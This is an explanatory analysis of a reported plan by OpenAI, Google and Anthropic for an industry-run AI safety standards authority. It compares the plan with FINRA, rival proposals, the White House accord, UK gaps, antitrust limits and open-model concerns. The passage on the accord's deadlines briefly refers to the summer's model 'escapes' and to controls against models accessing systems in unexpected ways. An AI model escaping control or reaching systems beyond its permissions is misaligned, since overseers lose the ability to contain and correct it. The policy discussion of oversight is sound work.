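OpenAI has confirmed the joint work on the record, but the claims about the authority's name, tasks and lack of a federal supervisor all come from The Information's unnamed sources. Stan and 李 rely on The Information's report, so they don't confirm it independently. It is safer to treat the authority as a plan, because as of 4 December 2026 no credible report had confirmed one news aggregator's claim that it had already launched.

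### What the authority would do

李 lists four reported tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specifying how labs should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made
- setting qualifications for independent auditors

The third task could help with disputes like the one in February 2026 over OpenAI's framework, when OpenAI decided what its own wording meant. A shared body could settle such disputes only if the companies had to accept its interpretation.

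The working group hasn't decided whether the authority should test models itself. A small federal centre in the Commerce Department already does some of this work, but some members doubt that it has the resources. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) supports their doubts. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Thomas puts the annual cost of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million, so the centre's whole budget would pay for about ten, with nothing left for computers. The authority could afford far more testing, but its testers would be paid by the developers whose models they test.

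Membership is also undecided. The group doesn't expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments, but it could include them later if their models became capable enough. The authority would set the benchmarks for deciding this, so its founders could help decide which of their competitors have to undergo tests.

People under discussion for senior posts include Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, is a possible scientific adviser. Some of the people on the list had not yet been approached. Barnes has long experience of testing models, but if she took the role, METR might be judging companies against standards that its own founder had helped write.

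Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft already have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum. The new authority is supposed to have more power to enforce standards and to take part in testing. These differences would be important, but they are the most uncertain parts of the plan. Someone who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and officials sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem.

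| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The planned authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory | Voluntary review at first, compulsory later | Undecided |
| Board | 12 public governors, 10 from industry | Independent majority | Only possible names reported |
| Government supervisor | SEC | US government | None |
| Checks | Inspects its members | Tests models before release | Undecided whether it tests models itself |
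| Penalty | Fines and other sanctions | Eventually, no access to the US market | Not set out |

The planned authority keeps FINRA's industry funding and broad purpose, but it lacks the legal powers that make FINRA's rules binding. Without them, it would resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care program more than FINRA. INPO, the nuclear operators' association, works without compulsory membership, but it has the backing of an insurer and a federal regulator.

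### Who could stop a release

In July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all wanted outside testing of models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), but they disagreed about who should have the final say. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a model from its first day. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted a US-led international forum, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies. Those that failed could lose access to frontier models and markets.

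| Plan | Who writes the rules | Who tests | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's agency | Federal government | Outside testers | The agency, immediately |
| Altman's forum | A US-led international body | Outside testers | The forum, by withholding certification |
| Hassabis's body | A board with an independent majority | The body, with government laboratories on national security | Nobody at first, later the body |
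| White House accord | Each company, under a short common list | An auditor the company hires | The company |
| The planned authority | A body the developers set up | Undecided | Nobody outside the company, on present reports |

Amodei's agency would have the clearest power, and it wouldn't depend on the companies' goodwill. Thomas objects that a president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so the agency's strictness would change with the party in power. The federal testing centre shows that this risk is real. Associated Press reports that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear that the centre's findings could be softened to suit the industry. A president couldn't remove the members of a private board, but the board would be closer to the companies.

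The White House accord is the only one of the five already in operation. President Trump and six companies signed it at the end of September 2026. It contains commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It is voluntary and not legally binding (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Meta and Nvidia signed although their chief executives had opposed new AI regulation, which suggests that they didn't expect the accord to be much of a burden.

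On 3 December officials met the signatories and set dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
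| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The second commitment is plainly a response to the summer's escapes. Outsiders can also check whether the companies meet the dates. But the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards they will audit, and each company chooses its own auditor. If the planned authority does set qualifications for auditors, it could partly address these problems.

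Britain has a better-funded tester but lacks some of the same powers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) lists ten gaps in how the UK deals with AI risks, including no legal right of access to models, no independent verification of companies' safety claims and no power to stop a dangerous model. Without a legal right of access, a tester depends on the developer's permission, which the developer can withdraw when the findings become inconvenient.

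The Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III presented to AI executives on 4 December, are much less specific. They call on developers and deployers to share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), but aren't meant to shape future regulation. Their best-known supporter in the industry is Hassabis, who gave up running Google's AI work in August and now chairs Google DeepMind.

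### Expertise and conflicts of interest

The main argument for an industry body is that the companies employ the people who understand the models. Thomas concedes that Congress could let a government agency pay $1 million salaries, charge the industry for them and skip the usual waiting periods for new rules. But he says Congress has never given a direct regulator this combination of powers, but has repeatedly given it to self-regulatory organisations. The EU AI Office has had difficulty matching industry salaries, which supports his argument.

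Critics reply that expertise is little help if the experts' employers lose money when a system fails a test. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry-funded evaluation to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated those securities. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner told a trade publication that "self-regulation is not viable", as Kahn reports.

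Hassabis replies that the body needs a lot of money to attract good staff and run large tests, and that most of it will probably have to come from industry. He proposed an independent majority on the board to stop the companies from controlling how the body spent the money. That is a reasonable answer for his July proposal, but a much weaker one for the planned authority, because nobody has reported that the three companies have agreed to an independent majority.

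Another reason to expect enforcement, according to Thomas, is that companies want someone to scrutinise their rivals. A given rule burdens some developers more than others, so one of them will usually benefit from strict enforcement. This might work for a rule that hurts only one company, but if a rule hurts them all, as a promise to pause would, they have more to gain by leaving one another alone.

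The threat of a tougher regulator would help here too, but the administration has been inconsistent. Trump has dismissed warnings about AI's risks as "hoaxes", but only months earlier his Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw a model. The companies may therefore want a standards body mainly to avoid further sudden interventions. If so, they would have a reason to make it credible to officials, but not necessarily to the public.

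### Antitrust law

Competition law limits what rival companies may agree to do together. In September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces that law along with the Justice Department, expressed skepticism about an exemption for AI safety. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, meaning that established companies could use the combination to keep out competitors.

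Mondaq's legal guide, *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, describes current and former officials from both parties as fairly sceptical. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, argued that existing law already covers dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said real cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any frontier lab with a specific concern.

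The companies' antitrust risk depends on what they agree about. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems if companies did it properly. Sharing reports of model flaws, misuse or incidents is similar. Any company can slow development by itself, but an agreement among competitors on release dates, investment in training or the speed of development is riskier, because it could reduce what they produce and may look like a cartel.

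The planned authority's work on incident reports and auditors therefore seems fairly safe legally. A rule that kept a model off the market would be more open to legal challenge, as would the coordinated slowdown Hassabis proposed. Officials could reduce the uncertainty by publishing guidance or reviewing a particular plan in advance, but neither step would create an exemption or prevent private companies from suing. The authority's lawyers may well advise it to avoid the decisions that would restrict its members most.

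### Open models and smaller developers

In September, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but said the dispute was over who writes them and whose interests they protect. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

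The big labs also have a commercial reason to want reviews to cover open models. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that open models trailed the leading closed American ones by little more than four months in September 2026. A 30-day review would use up about a quarter of that lead if only the closed labs had to undergo it. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told the site that he thought many of the labs' safety concerns were genuine but that the labs also stood to gain commercially. Their public statements can't show whether safety or business matters more to them.

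The companies reply that they want to regulate only the few models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Hassabis also promised the open-source community a place on his board, and told Axios that the risks would come from the big labs' own future models as well as open ones. Thomas adds that taking part would cost little compared with training a frontier model. His argument is convincing for a well-funded start-up but less so for a small business that adapts an open model, because the business might have to prove the safety of a model it didn't train.

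Thomas proposes a way to deal with this. His rules would initially cover developers of models that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. The government supervisor would test open models at public expense and keep a register of those that passed. A business could use a registered model without repeating the tests, but would have to declare, under threat of a penalty, that it hadn't weakened the safeguards. Foreign developers and businesses that use open models would have no vote on the rules, much like website owners in the CA/Browser Forum.

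### Conditions for a body outsiders could trust

Thomas agrees with Nguyen and colleagues that outsiders need real power and that testers need access to models a company uses only internally. They disagree about how much one organisation should do.

| Question | Thomas | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | The industry body's technical staff, subject to government approval | A body that takes no money from AI companies |
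| Who tests and audits? | The industry body's own staff, in separate teams | Public-interest organisations, with companies paying for shared tools |
| How do testers get access? | Membership is compulsory | Companies commit money and access together, for several years |
| Where do outsiders come in? | An independent majority of two or three on the board | Seats for allied governments and public-interest groups |

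Thomas would raise the money through a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to customers. As a hypothetical example, a 0.1% levy on $100 billion of spending would raise $100 million, ten times what the federal testing centre gets. No single developer could then threaten to withhold its contribution. But Google is both a developer and a large seller of computing power, so the levy would only partly separate the funding from developers. Nguyen and colleagues would take no money from developers for writing rules, but they would need a government or charitable donor to pay for it, and the federal government has not been generous so far.

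In Thomas's plan, a candidate for independent governor needs majority support from both the industry governors and the independent ones. This should produce people both sides respect, but it also lets the industry governors reject anyone they consider too strict. The first independent governors need a different procedure, because no independent governors are there yet to approve them. He suggests that Congress name them or set up a selection committee that includes civil society.

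Thomas would let the government supervisor ask the body for a rule on a particular subject by a fixed date, and write the rule itself if the body's answer was inadequate. This is meant to stop the body from writing one easy set of rules and then doing nothing. It combines the electricity regulator's power to demand a proposal from the grid's self-regulator with the SEC's power to change FINRA's rules directly. The electricity regulator can't currently penalise a poor proposal. Thomas would also let companies' safety officers hold a licence from the body, which they could lose for signing off on a bad test.

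Nguyen and colleagues worry more about what the tests can prove. Benchmarks quickly become too easy, results often come without a margin of error, and models change after testing. They therefore propose certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one version of a model, and saying openly that early results are provisional. But such a certificate would have the same weakness as one for ISO/IEC 42001. A body with the power to stop releases would also need to test the models.

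Most of these conditions need a new law, but Thomas thinks the president could begin without one. Under the Defense Production Act, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement between developers that would be exempt from antitrust law. The federal testing centre would approve the resulting standards, and government departments would buy AI only from companies that followed them. A developer that refused would lose government contracts, a more definite penalty than any yet reported for the planned authority.
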